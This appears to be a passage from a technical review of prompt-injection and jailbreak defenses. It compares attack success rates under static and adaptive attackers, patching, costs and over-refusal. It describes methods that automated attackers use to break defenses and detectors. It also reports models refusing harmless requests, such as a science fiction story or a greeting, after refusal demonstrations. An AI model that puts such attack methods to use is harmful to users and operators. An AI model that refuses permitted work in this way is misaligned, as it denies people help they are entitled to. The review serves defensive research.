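The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each tool's injections and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen.

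The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Its highest attack success rate was 47.5% (19 of 40 tasks hijacked), compared with 27.5% (11 of 40) for the copy trained on the smaller collection. The researchers tested only these 40 tasks, which they had picked because simple attacks already worked on them, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried.

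Their explanation is that an attack tool tends to keep using a trick once it finds one. For example, it may tell the agent on task after task that the user's request is already complete. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training on such a collection therefore gives thorough protection against only a few tricks.

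As a remedy, *PIPETTE* sorts working injections by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for using one it hasn't used before. The defended model also learns to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of harmless tasks after this training, up from 61.86%, so it hadn't simply learned to stop whenever something looked suspicious.

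This complicates the earlier finding that writing many variants of one jailbreak greatly improves a guard. Peng and colleagues were trying to stop an attack that the operator had already seen, and many variants of it are useful for that purpose. An agent that faces new kinds of attack needs a wider range of attacks in its training data, and counting successful attacks is a poor way to measure that range.

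### Where the demonstrations go

In Shi and colleagues' tests on the older Gemini 1.5 models, the effect of demonstrations depended heavily on the model. With demonstrations in the prompt, Actor-Critic had an ASR of 89% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 14.6% on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two developers who each tested a different one of these models would have reached opposite conclusions about the defense.

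The position of the demonstrations made almost as large a difference. On Flash, ASRs were between 90% and 96% with demonstrations in the system prompt, but 19.8% with a single demonstration after the retrieved email.

This suggests that the model gives extra weight to recent text, which the simple Bayesian account doesn't allow for. A demonstration in the system prompt comes long before the attacker's instruction in the email, but a demonstration placed after the email is the last text the model reads.

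The late demonstration also lowered the quality of Gemini's answers, plausibly because text that draws the model away from the attacker's instruction can also draw it away from the user's question. Shi and colleagues' result therefore isn't a reason to move every demonstration to the end, but it does show that the 89% on Flash is too narrow a basis for concluding that demonstrations don't work against prompt injection.

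### An earlier comparison of examples and fine-tuning

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, the first benchmark for planted instructions. The paper also compared demonstrations with fine-tuning, though only under static attacks. BIPIA covers five tasks: answering questions about emails, web pages and tables, summarizing news, and helping with code.

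They wrote 50 types of attack with five instructions each. Some are meant to distract the model from its task, some to alter its answer, and others to cause a specific harm such as spreading a fake download. They used half the types for training and half for testing, so the test attacks differed somewhat from the training attacks. Placing each instruction at the beginning, middle or end of the material gave 86,250 test prompts. Instructions at the end worked best, which fits the Gemini result on position.

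The demonstrations showed the model answering a request about outside material without obeying the instruction planted in it. A second defense, which used no attack data, moved the outside material into an earlier turn of the conversation so that the user's request stood alone in the latest turn. Both defenses also included a reminder not to follow instructions in the material.

For fine-tuning, Yi and colleagues paired the training attacks with GPT-4's answers to clean versions of the same prompts. They also added two tokens to the model's vocabulary to mark where outside material begins and ends, and kept the written reminder.

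| Model | No defense | Demonstrations | Material in an earlier turn | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31.0% | 24.1% | 20.6% | not run |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.2% | 18.8% | 18.4% | not run |
| Vicuna 7B | 12.4% | 8.9% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 15.3% | 16.6% | 10.2% | 0.5% |

Fine-tuning was clearly the most effective defense on the two models where it was tested. Demonstrations helped a little on three models but did slight harm on Vicuna 13B, where the success rate of attacks through email rose from 12.4% without a defense to 23.5% with demonstrations. Moving the material to an earlier turn worked better than demonstrations on all four models, so, as with the Gemini warning, a simple change to the prompt was more effective than a change that used attack data.

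The averages combine tasks with very different results. On GPT-4, demonstrations cut the ASR from 28.6% to 0.6% for code, but only from 27.9% to 23.8% for questions about web pages. Code made up less than a tenth of the test prompts but accounted for about a third of the overall improvement. Yi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 follows a reminder better when the outside material is short.

The comparison also favors fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could draw on 626,250 training prompts, while a single prompt holds only a few examples. The fine-tuned model also saw markers around the outside material. When Yi and colleagues removed parts of the defense, they removed the markers and the adversarial training together, so the results don't show how much of the protection came from the attack data. Removing the written reminder had less effect.

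To test answer quality, Yi and colleagues compared training answers from three sources and measured general ability with MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10. Their tests are relevant to the Gemini team's later choice to use training answers in the model's own style.

| Source of the training answers | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.81 | 5.21 |
| Reference answers from the datasets | 4.29 | 1.66 |
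| The model's own answers | 4.57 | 4.34 |
| GPT-4's answers | 4.83 | 4.55 |

The reference answers badly degraded the larger model, which supports the Gemini team's worry about unfamiliar text. But GPT-4's answers did less damage than the model's own. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so GPT-4's style may have been fairly familiar to it. The model's own answers also failed to protect the smaller model on code, where the ASR rose from 16.3% to 22.4%.

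Demonstrations also lowered the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in GPT-4's answer on prompts without attacks, from 69.9% to 65.9%. With the material in an earlier turn, that share rose to 72.0%.

All of these attacks were static. An ASR of 0.5% on BIPIA is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to ignore ordinary but unfamiliar instructions. As the Gemini results show, it is very little evidence that the model can resist an attacker who can test injections on the finished model.

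Yi and colleagues found that, across 25 models, those with higher user ratings also tended to have higher ASRs, with a correlation of 0.64. This affects every comparison between models. They suggest that models that follow instructions better also follow an attacker's instructions better. Among the 19 much newer models in *INFUSE*, greater capability alone still didn't bring robustness.

### Newer tests

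Comparisons from 2026 give more evidence about warnings, classifiers and fine-tuning than about demonstrations. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested detectors and fine-tuned models on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for agents. It compared the most successful static attack against each defense with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across all defenses was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The gap was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, at 11.5 percentage points.

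The study gives two reasons for the gap, both consistent with the evidence above. First, many defenses evaluate each piece of retrieved text separately, without checking whether the agent's next action serves the user. Second, adversarial training fails when its examples cover too few attack strategies.

Written instructions have had mixed results. In *INFUSE*, which covers 41,824 agent runs, they were the most effective single defense, although their effect on the agents' ordinary work varied by model. *MINE* (2026) found almost the reverse on Llama 3.1 70B. Two written-instruction defenses let through 61.1% and 80.1% of attacks on questions about short documents, and more than 97% when the documents were longer. Repeating the user's request after the document worked better, with attack success rates of 16.3% and 39.8%.

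The unusual attack in *MINE* planted two passages at opposite ends of the document, both matched to the document's topic, to get past a filter that removes irrelevant text. The written instructions failed against it even though it wasn't designed to beat them. A warning can help only if the model can tell which text it refers to, which is hard when a planted passage reads like the rest of the document. The difference from Gemini may come from the attack, the model or the wording of the warning, and these studies can't separate them.

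Such disagreements seem to be common. *PIArena* (2026), a platform that runs many defenses on many benchmarks, found that defenses that work on one benchmark often fail on another. This is a good reason to trust comparisons within a study more than comparisons between studies, and to be cautious about applying even Google's results beyond the calendar task.

Work on fine-tuning has moved toward training models to behave the same with and without an injection, as in *RAISED*. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares training a model to give the same output in both cases with training it to have the same internal activations. Both methods greatly reduced the success of static attacks on five models. Matching activations did better against an attacker trained on the defended model, but only on single requests, not on agents with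 tools.

Google also combines several layers of defense to protect Gemini in Workspace, its office software, and says it finds and catalogs new attacks so that it can update them. According to daily.dev's summary of Google's account, the company expands each new attack into synthetic examples and retrains its classifiers on them. It also revises the prompts, trains Gemini to ignore planted instructions, and uses fixed rules that, for example, clean up web addresses and limit which tools the assistant can use in sequence.

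## How the defenses hold up against attackers who adapt

The Gemini defenses looked much better against recorded attacks than against attackers who could keep trying. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses for the same weakness. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original papers, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

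### How the attacks worked

Nasr and colleagues built three automated attacks that use the loop of proposing, scoring and revising described in the introduction. For each defense, they picked the one they thought most likely to beat it. The first follows the model's gradients, the second trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and the third is a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked defended agents for $20,000 in prizes.

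In the search results, a scenario counts as a success if any of the 800 queries works. An ASR of 95% therefore means that at least one query worked in 95% of scenarios, although most individual queries may have failed.

The table gives results for 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with markers, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The last four defenses are detectors.

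| Defense | Static ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to succeed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

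The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of defense. GPT-5 Mini with no defense resisted the attacks in a quarter of the scenarios, more than Gemini did with any defense except PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that attackers with a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

### Defenses in the prompt

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had static ASRs as low as 1%, but the search raised them to 95% or more on three of the four models tested. The 1% makes Spotlighting look more effective than it is, because it was measured on Meta SecAlign, which its developers had already fine-tuned against injections. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely helped even against static attacks.

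A third prompt defense, RPO, does use red-team data. It optimizes protective text against recorded and automated jailbreaks. On HarmBench, the gradient attack succeeded against it 96% of the time and the reinforcement-learning attack 98%.

None of the twelve defenses used refusal demonstrations, so the study doesn't test in-context defense directly. The adaptive results described earlier are better evidence, and in those in-context defense did poorly on both open models and Gemini. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports a test against a prompt containing 205 examples of harmful compliance. Refusal demonstrations lowered the ASR only from 61% to 54%, while written warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. The attack wasn't designed to beat the warnings, so the 2% is a static result.

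Defenses in the prompt fail because the model responds to everything it reads, including what the attacker writes. The developer chooses a few demonstrations in advance. The attacker can then try adding more examples, or writing text that seems more relevant to the task, and see which version the model follows.

### Defenses in the weights

Meta SecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and against StruQ, which, like Meta SecAlign, was trained to ignore injections. Schwinn had already broken Circuit Breakers in 2024 by altering embeddings, but the reinforcement-learning attack used text that a user could type.

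Training reduces the loss on a sample of attacks, and an adaptive attacker looks for attacks outside that sample. This explanation fits Circuit Breakers less well, because that defense learns from harmful answers, although Nasr and colleagues group it with defenses trained on existing attacks. Its failure suggests that a sample of answers can also be too narrow.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested twelve defenses, distinguishes training on a fixed set of attacks from optimizing new attacks during training, as R2D2 does. In research on image classifiers, only the second approach produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. Even that may not be enough if the attacker used in training is too weak. Data Sentinel, one of the twelve defenses, is a detector trained through a similar contest between attacker and defender, and the paper's reinforcement-learning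 attack still bypassed it in every case.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports a small experiment that adds to the earlier evidence that narrow coverage of attacks in training causes problems. Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on static attacks and on generated attacks, most of which followed two templates. This lowered the average attack success rate on unseen static attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, but raised it on one unseen family from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive search still succeeded in 40% of cases after training, compared with 57.5% before.

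The researchers then rewarded the attacker for variety and trained the model to check each action against the user's request. After this, each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. This is one of the best results for fine-tuning under adaptive attack, but the adaptive tests used only 40 scenarios and all the attackers were automated.

OpenAI has tried training against a live attacker on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that trains alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker earns a reward for a successful attack, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it calls its most robust model against prompt injection so far. Wallace and colleagues still write that robustness "remains far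 from solved".

*CoER* (2026) describes a smaller system in which attacker and defender also improve together. After training, the researchers froze the defender and kept optimizing the attacker, but its attacks still rarely succeeded. This is a more useful test than replaying old attacks, although a different kind of attacker might succeed more often.

### More harmful examples

Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning, even on many-shot attacks themselves, raised the number of harmful examples an attacker needed without removing the trend toward success as examples were added. If p is the probability of a harmful answer after n examples, the trend is roughly

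−E[log p] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here C sets the starting difficulty, α is the rate at which the model learns from the examples, and K is a floor. Fine-tuning raised C but left α almost unchanged. If K is 0 and α is 0.5, the attacker needs four times as many examples to offset a doubling of C, which is an obstacle when the prompt has limited space. But combining the examples with another jailbreak can lower C again, and larger models tended to have a higher α.

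Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) later reported more encouraging results in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks with safe final answers, and removed the markers that make an attacker's invented dialogue look like real turns in the conversation. On three of four datasets, adding examples to the attack no longer made the harmful answer more likely. On the fourth, it still did, but the effect was weaker, and they estimate that the attack would need a prompt about four times the model's maximum length to work.

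The two studies may disagree because they trained on attacks of different lengths. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to 10 examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery tested with up to 48, a length their training data covered. Their result shows that fine-tuning can flatten the trend within the range of lengths used in training, but not whether it can do so in the much longer prompts that newer models accept.

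### Classifiers

The search attack beat three of the four detectors in at least 90% of scenarios on Gemini, and PIGuard in 71%. Human participants also found 123 injections that got past detectors.

An attacker who sees which messages a classifier blocks can look for the boundary between what it blocks and what it allows. In these tests the attacker also saw the classifier's confidence score, which shows whether a failed attempt came closer to getting through than earlier ones. An operator can hide the score, but the attacker still learns something from each blocked message.

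Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block harmless mail.

Three of the detectors are small fine-tuned classifiers, and the fourth is Google's proprietary Model Armor. Their results are a poor guide to how well a larger classifier can do on a narrower subject. Attackers spent thousands of hours on the Constitutional Classifiers described earlier and found only a few universal jailbreaks, though those classifiers had to recognize dangerous weapons information, which is easier to define than an unwanted instruction in an email.

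### Limits of the comparison

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their rates to rank defenses. They tested each defense with a different attack, and often with a different benchmark and definition of success. The table above is more consistent, but they report that the search varies a good deal between runs. The fall from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini might therefore be partly luck.

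The budgets were also deliberately large, to test whether a defense could be broken at all. On the 29 scenarios attacked by both people and the search, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors people, since hundreds of participants made separate attempts. Of the participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

They left out systems that plan every action before reading untrusted material, because planted text can't change the plan in most of the chosen scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing defenses of this general kind, which enforce rules outside the model, against an attacker who knows the rules.

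### Stronger attackers in 2026

Later work has mostly confirmed that static tests overstate protection, but newer models are much harder to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now resist nearly all older static injections. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models also had attack success rates below 1% on attacks that people had written against other models in a public competition.

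To test whether the problem was solved, the Google DeepMind team built a stronger attacker made up of sixteen agents, which work in pairs, share notes and study each other's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker has up to 320 queries to make the model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. The action is usually harmless, so a model can't pass just by recognizing danger.

| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, full budget |
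|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |

A tester using only Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker would have found no weakness in Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. The stronger attacker found weaknesses in 13 scenarios within the same limit, and in 34 with the full budget. Even an adaptive test can therefore give false reassurance if the attacker is too weak or stops too early.

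Google had switched off the defenses that surround Gemini in its products, so these rates describe the models alone. In a separate test with those defenses on, agents attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in the 80 AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had used, and succeeded in 6 of the 80 within 25 queries. The 2025 search had typically needed only 13 queries against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks now seem harder, though the two tests used different attackers and models.

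Attackers also gain from what they learn between attempts. Wallace and colleagues gave one attacking model the same number of queries either as independent tries or as a sequence in which it could revise its work. The model succeeded more often when it could revise, especially with many queries.

Weak defenses can still reduce the number of successful attacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tests three defenses that need no training, on two open models, against an attacker with ten attempts per request. The attacker found 664 successful attacks across the three defenses combined and 366 against the undefended models. If every setup faced the same requests, the defended total averages about 221 per defense, or 40% fewer than with no defense. The layered defense had the lowest attack success rate in both the static and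 adaptive tests.

### Slowing attackers and patching quickly

Peng and colleagues accept that attackers may eventually break any fixed defense. They point to a decade of limited progress on robust image classifiers, and to language-model defenses that people broke within hours of release. They conclude that a developer could instead watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears.

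Slowing the attacker down helps because each failed attempt gives the operator a chance to notice the attack. In the AgentDojo tests, the median successful search took 14 queries against Llama 3.3 70B, 37 against Meta SecAlign, a fine-tuned version of it, and 93 against Meta SecAlign with PIGuard. If the operator has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, an attacker has about a 49% chance of staying unnoticed for 14 attempts, but less than 1% for 93. This advantage disappears if the attacker can practice on a private copy of the system.

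Patching also works much better when one repair stops a whole family of attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) uses a simple model in which each round of testing picks one of N possible attacks at random. If k attacks remain unpatched, the expected wait for the next discovery is N/k rounds. With 1,000 attacks and a separate patch for each, patching them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks form 10 equal families and one patch fixes a family, it takes about 29 rounds. Real attackers don't choose at random, but the example shows why a guard that learns the bookshop's make-believe trick is far more useful than one that memorizes a single message.

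The defenses still depend on the developer catching new jailbreaks in time and on no single failure being catastrophic. Peng and colleagues suggest bug bounties as one way to find jailbreaks sooner. They say the developer also needs a process for testing and releasing updates quickly, and each update has to stop variations of the attack. They also warn that attackers who know how the patching works may find ways to exploit it.

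A test of patching has to account for how quickly a real attacker could use the model's answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers a developer who patches every 24 hours. Someone carrying out a harmful project might use only a few answers in that time, while a red teamer with a prepared list could ask every question at once. The proposed test therefore also applies a patch once the red teamer has received as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day.

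The disagreement is partly about what counts as security. Nasr and colleagues don't regard a defense as secure if an attacker can beat it with a day on a cluster of processors. That standard is sensible for an agent with access to private email, because one successful injection can leak the data and a later patch can't undo the leak. Against a jailbreaker who needs many answers over several weeks, a defense that lasts only until the next update may be enough.

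## What each defense costs in helpfulness, refusals and computing

A defense can lower the quality of the model's answers, make the system refuse harmless requests, add computing to every request, and take work to build and check. The size of each drawback depends largely on whether the developer uses the red-team data as in-context demonstrations, to fine-tune the model, or to train a classifier.

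Demonstrations take almost no effort to write or delete, but they sit in the prompt, so the model processes them again for every customer, and they can influence any answer it gives. Fine-tuning doesn't increase the computing needed to run the model, because a model does the same amount per word whatever its weights are. But new weights can change any of the model's abilities, so the developer has to recheck all of them before release. A classifier doesn't change the answers it lets through, but it can block harmless requests. It also has to screen every message, though Anthropic's 2026 classifiers add only about 1% to the computing.

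### Refused stories and unchanged scores

In *DeepInception*, which introduced the nested-story jailbreak, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed that a refusal demonstration can make a model refuse harmless requests. They gave Llama 2 one demonstration, a request for help with a serious crime followed by a two-sentence refusal, and then asked for some science fiction. The model apologized and said it couldn't write a story that promoted illegal activities, including the crime in the demonstration. Without the demonstration, it wrote the story. With the demonstration, it also answered a simple greeting by warning that it wouldn't help with that crime.

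The demonstration is an earlier turn in the conversation, so the model may have treated the story as a follow-up to the criminal request. A bookseller who had just refused such a request might also be wary of the same customer's next one.

Li and colleagues showed only a few conversations, so we can't tell how often this happens. Wei and colleagues found that scores on GLUE and MT-Bench barely changed. Both findings can be true, because occasional refusals have little effect on an average score. GPT-4 scored 8.89 out of 10 on MT-Bench before the demonstrations. If they had made it refuse one question in 50, and each refusal scored 1, the average would have dropped by about 0.16. The score rose by 0.35, so other variation could easily have hidden such a drop.

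Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured refusals and ability on the same models. With refusal demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B still solved 81% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but the share of ordinary user requests it refused outright rose from 1.6% to 4.3%. That share also rose on Mistral 7B, from 2.0% to 3.5%, and on Gemma 2 9B, from 2.8% to 4.7%.

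A more extreme case in the same study is a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. It did not change GSM8K scores on the three models with reported scores, but with the filter on, each of the six models in the refusal test refused between 42% and 45% of ordinary requests, presumably because real messages are messier than benchmark questions. Given those refusals, it is strange that Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of filter as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants because it preserves ability and adds little overhead.

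Demonstrations may also lower accuracy in one subject but not in others. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, they lowered Llama's accuracy on health from 53% to 36% but hardly changed its accuracy on law or mathematics. Mistral and Qwen2 did not show this drop. If Llama was refusing medical questions, its result would fit well with the story examples.

I would be cautious about that result, though, because another result in the same table is hard to believe. Adding Llama Guard supposedly lowered Llama's accuracy on law from 31% to 9%, about what random guessing would score with ten options. A guard can lower accuracy only by blocking questions, so it would have had to block nearly all of them. Yet the same guard blocked very few of the study's openly unsafe requests. An error in scoring or formatting the questions may explain this, and it could also have affected the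 health score.

### What the over-refusal benchmarks contain

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look dangerous. For example, a prompt might ask which thriller would kill a few hours on a train, and a model that reacts to the word "kill" would refuse to recommend one. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes XSTest as having 250 handwritten prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

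The unsafe prompts matter because a model could pass the harmless half by answering everything. OR-Bench, a larger benchmark, includes 600 toxic prompts in ten categories for the same reason.

Refusal demonstrations raised the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that DeepSeek-V2-Lite refused outright from 6.8% to 11.7%, but lowered it for Qwen2 7B from 8.0% to 6.4%. Mistral had the worst combination, refusing more of the harmless prompts (from 0.4% to 2.4%) and also accepting more of the unsafe ones (from 28% to 35%). This supports the earlier suspicion that refusal demonstrations can make a model more reluctant without making it better at recognizing harm.

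Models that refuse more aren't reliably safer. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models on OR-Bench and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Llama 3 8B refused to build a website on the grounds that it would feature "debatable content".

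When a developer trains one model harder on attacks, refusals of harmless requests often rise as successful attacks fall. Comparing the 21 models can hide this tradeoff because they also differ in their training data, their size and the skill of their developers.

XSTest and OR-Bench also miss several kinds of over-refusal. The science fiction request that Llama 2 refused contains no alarming words, so it wouldn't belong in a collection of prompts that look dangerous. The customer's greeting got a bizarre warning in reply, which a count of refusals would score as a success. XSTest may be getting too easy for the best current models, and a model that passes it could still refuse a long role-play that looks like a jailbreak.

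The benchmarks also can't show how often a real service would refuse harmless requests, because that depends on what people send. A model that refuses 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest might refuse almost nobody at the bookshop, where few customers ask harmless questions that sound dangerous. Peng and colleagues used ordinary WildChat conversations for this reason.

Agents also need their own tests. Shi and colleagues tried a classifier that read the whole prompt, including the retrieved email, to look for planted instructions. It raised false alarms on 82.1% of harmless requests to summarize spam emails with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 31.1% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They think this happened because the classifier's developers had trained it to detect unsafe content, and spam resembles some of that content. Neither XSTest nor OR-Bench would have revealed the problem, since it appears only when the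 system reads email written by someone else.

### Training on attacks and harmless lookalikes

Llama 2 wrongly refused more borderline questions as Meta added safety data, even though its training data also included harmless examples. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) measured what happens without any harmless examples, and then with one for each attack.

The researchers gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 jailbreaks and sampled 64 answers to each. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The researchers kept the 2,388 jailbreaks that worked at least once but not every time, so that each came with a safe answer the model had written itself. They then trained the model on the half of these jailbreaks that had worked most often.

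For the mixed version, the researchers alternated these attacks with harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, such as long role-plays with an innocent purpose, and paired each harmless prompt with a helpful answer. They trained a control version only on ordinary harmless prompts.

| Llama 3 8B | Attack success rate | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
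|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Attacks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Attacks and harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

The model trained only on attacks had mostly learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. At the bookshop, it would refuse most children's requests for a pirate story. The control model's refusals rose much less, so fine-tuning in general can't explain the attack-trained model's larger increase.

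Adding the harmless lookalikes removed more than half of the extra refusals but also erased about a third of the improvement in safety. The model still refused plain harmless prompts about three times as often as the original model did. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, showed the same pattern with even more refusals.

The choice of attacks involves a similar tradeoff. When Gupta and colleagues used a random half of the jailbreaks instead of the hardest ones, with the same lookalikes, the ASR rose from 5.1% to 7.9%, but refusals of the harmless lookalikes fell from 49.0% to 30.0%. All these attacks were static, so the safety gain from using the hardest ones might shrink against an attacker who adapts, while the model would still refuse more harmless requests.

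Fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce helpfulness this much. Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably reducing its performance on other tasks. This may be partly because the attacks were prompt injections. Each corrected answer completes the user's task, so it also teaches the model to be helpful, whereas training on jailbreaks mostly teaches it to refuse.

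Training a model's reasoning may also reduce refusals of harmless requests. *AdvChain* (2025) describes training on examples in which the model starts to hesitate over a harmless request, notices the mistake and answers. Models trained this way refused far fewer harmless prompts than conventionally trained ones. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell on both models tested, from 51.3% to 49.3% on DeepSeek-R1-7B and from 71.4% to 69.5% on Qwen3-4B. Changes on an easier mathematics test and a coding test were smaller.

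### The bill for four demonstrations

In the Gemini study, Shi and colleagues estimated that demonstrations add about 100 tokens for a general description plus 200 for each example. With k examples, the addition is

100 + 200k tokens per request

Four examples therefore add 900 tokens. At 10 million requests a day, the model has to process 9 billion extra tokens every day.

Suppose the developer instead fine-tunes on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. One pass over the data takes 3 million tokens, and demonstrations add the same number of tokens to the service's processing in about 29 seconds. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computing as reading it, so one pass uses about as much computing as the demonstrations do in a minute and a half.

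Prompt caching greatly reduces the cost of demonstrations. When many requests begin with identical text, the provider can save the model's internal calculations for that text and reuse them. In December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $2 per million input tokens normally and $0.10 per million for tokens read from the cache. The demonstrations would cost $18,000 a day without caching and $900 with it. The cache expires after five minutes without use, but a service with over 100 requests a second would keep it from expiring, so the charge for writing to it would add little to the bill.

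The minimum length for caching can change the bill. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caches repeated text of at least 512 tokens, so the 900 tokens of demonstrations qualify. OpenAI's minimum for its newer models is 1,024 tokens, so the demonstrations wouldn't qualify unless the prompt also began with other fixed instructions. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.1 Sol at the same two prices as Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a developer with nothing else to cache could cut the daily bill from $18,000 to about $1,000 by adding 124 tokens of useful instructions.

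Caching works only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same, so it suits a fixed set of demonstrations but not a system that retrieves different ones for each message. Four retrieved examples of 200 tokens each would cost about $16,000 a day at the uncached price, plus the cost of the search.

Prompt caching doesn't save computing on demonstrations placed after a retrieved email, because the email is different every time. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, this position protected better than the start of the prompt, where caching does help. But it lowered the quality score of ordinary summaries from 0.29 to as little as 0.12, while putting the demonstrations at the start left the score almost unchanged.

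OpenAI charges $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, so one pass over the 3 million tokens would cost $75, which looks cheap even compared with the cached price. But OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, and for existing users the $75 doesn't cover most of the work that fine-tuning involves.

### Making and checking an update

Producing the training examples can take far more computing than training on them. For Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues generated 320,000 answers and collected three verdicts on each to choose about 1,200 attacks for training.

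Testing the finished system by attacking it also takes a lot of computing. Demonstrations may take almost no effort to write, but finding out whether they work takes as much computing as it does for any other defense. Shi and colleagues used about 182,000 queries in three adaptive attacks against Gemini 2.0 with demonstrations, and nearly all of those queries were for Beam Search. Even at 1,000 tokens a query, that is 182 million tokens, about 60 times as many as the single training pass in the example above. Across all eight defenses they tested this way, the attacks took nearly 600,000 queries.

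The developer also has to check what the update broke, which programmers call regression testing. How much testing is needed depends on the defense. After a guard update, the developer only has to test which messages the guard blocks, because the answering model stays the same. This helps explain how Sangfor could update its guard within a day. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which can affect everything the model does, including mathematics, coding, translation and tool use. Demonstrations can affect all of these too, but the operator can delete them within minutes if something goes wrong.

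Small increases in over-refusal take a lot of data to detect. Suppose the bookshop's assistant refuses 1% of harmless requests and an update raises this to 1.5%. At 10 million harmless requests a day, the update would cause 50,000 more refusals daily. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level, the developer needs about 7,700 harmless requests for each version of the model. XSTest has 250, which is far too few. A bad result in one area may also not show up in the average, so the developer needs a separate sample of similar size for health questions, role-play and any other use it cares about.

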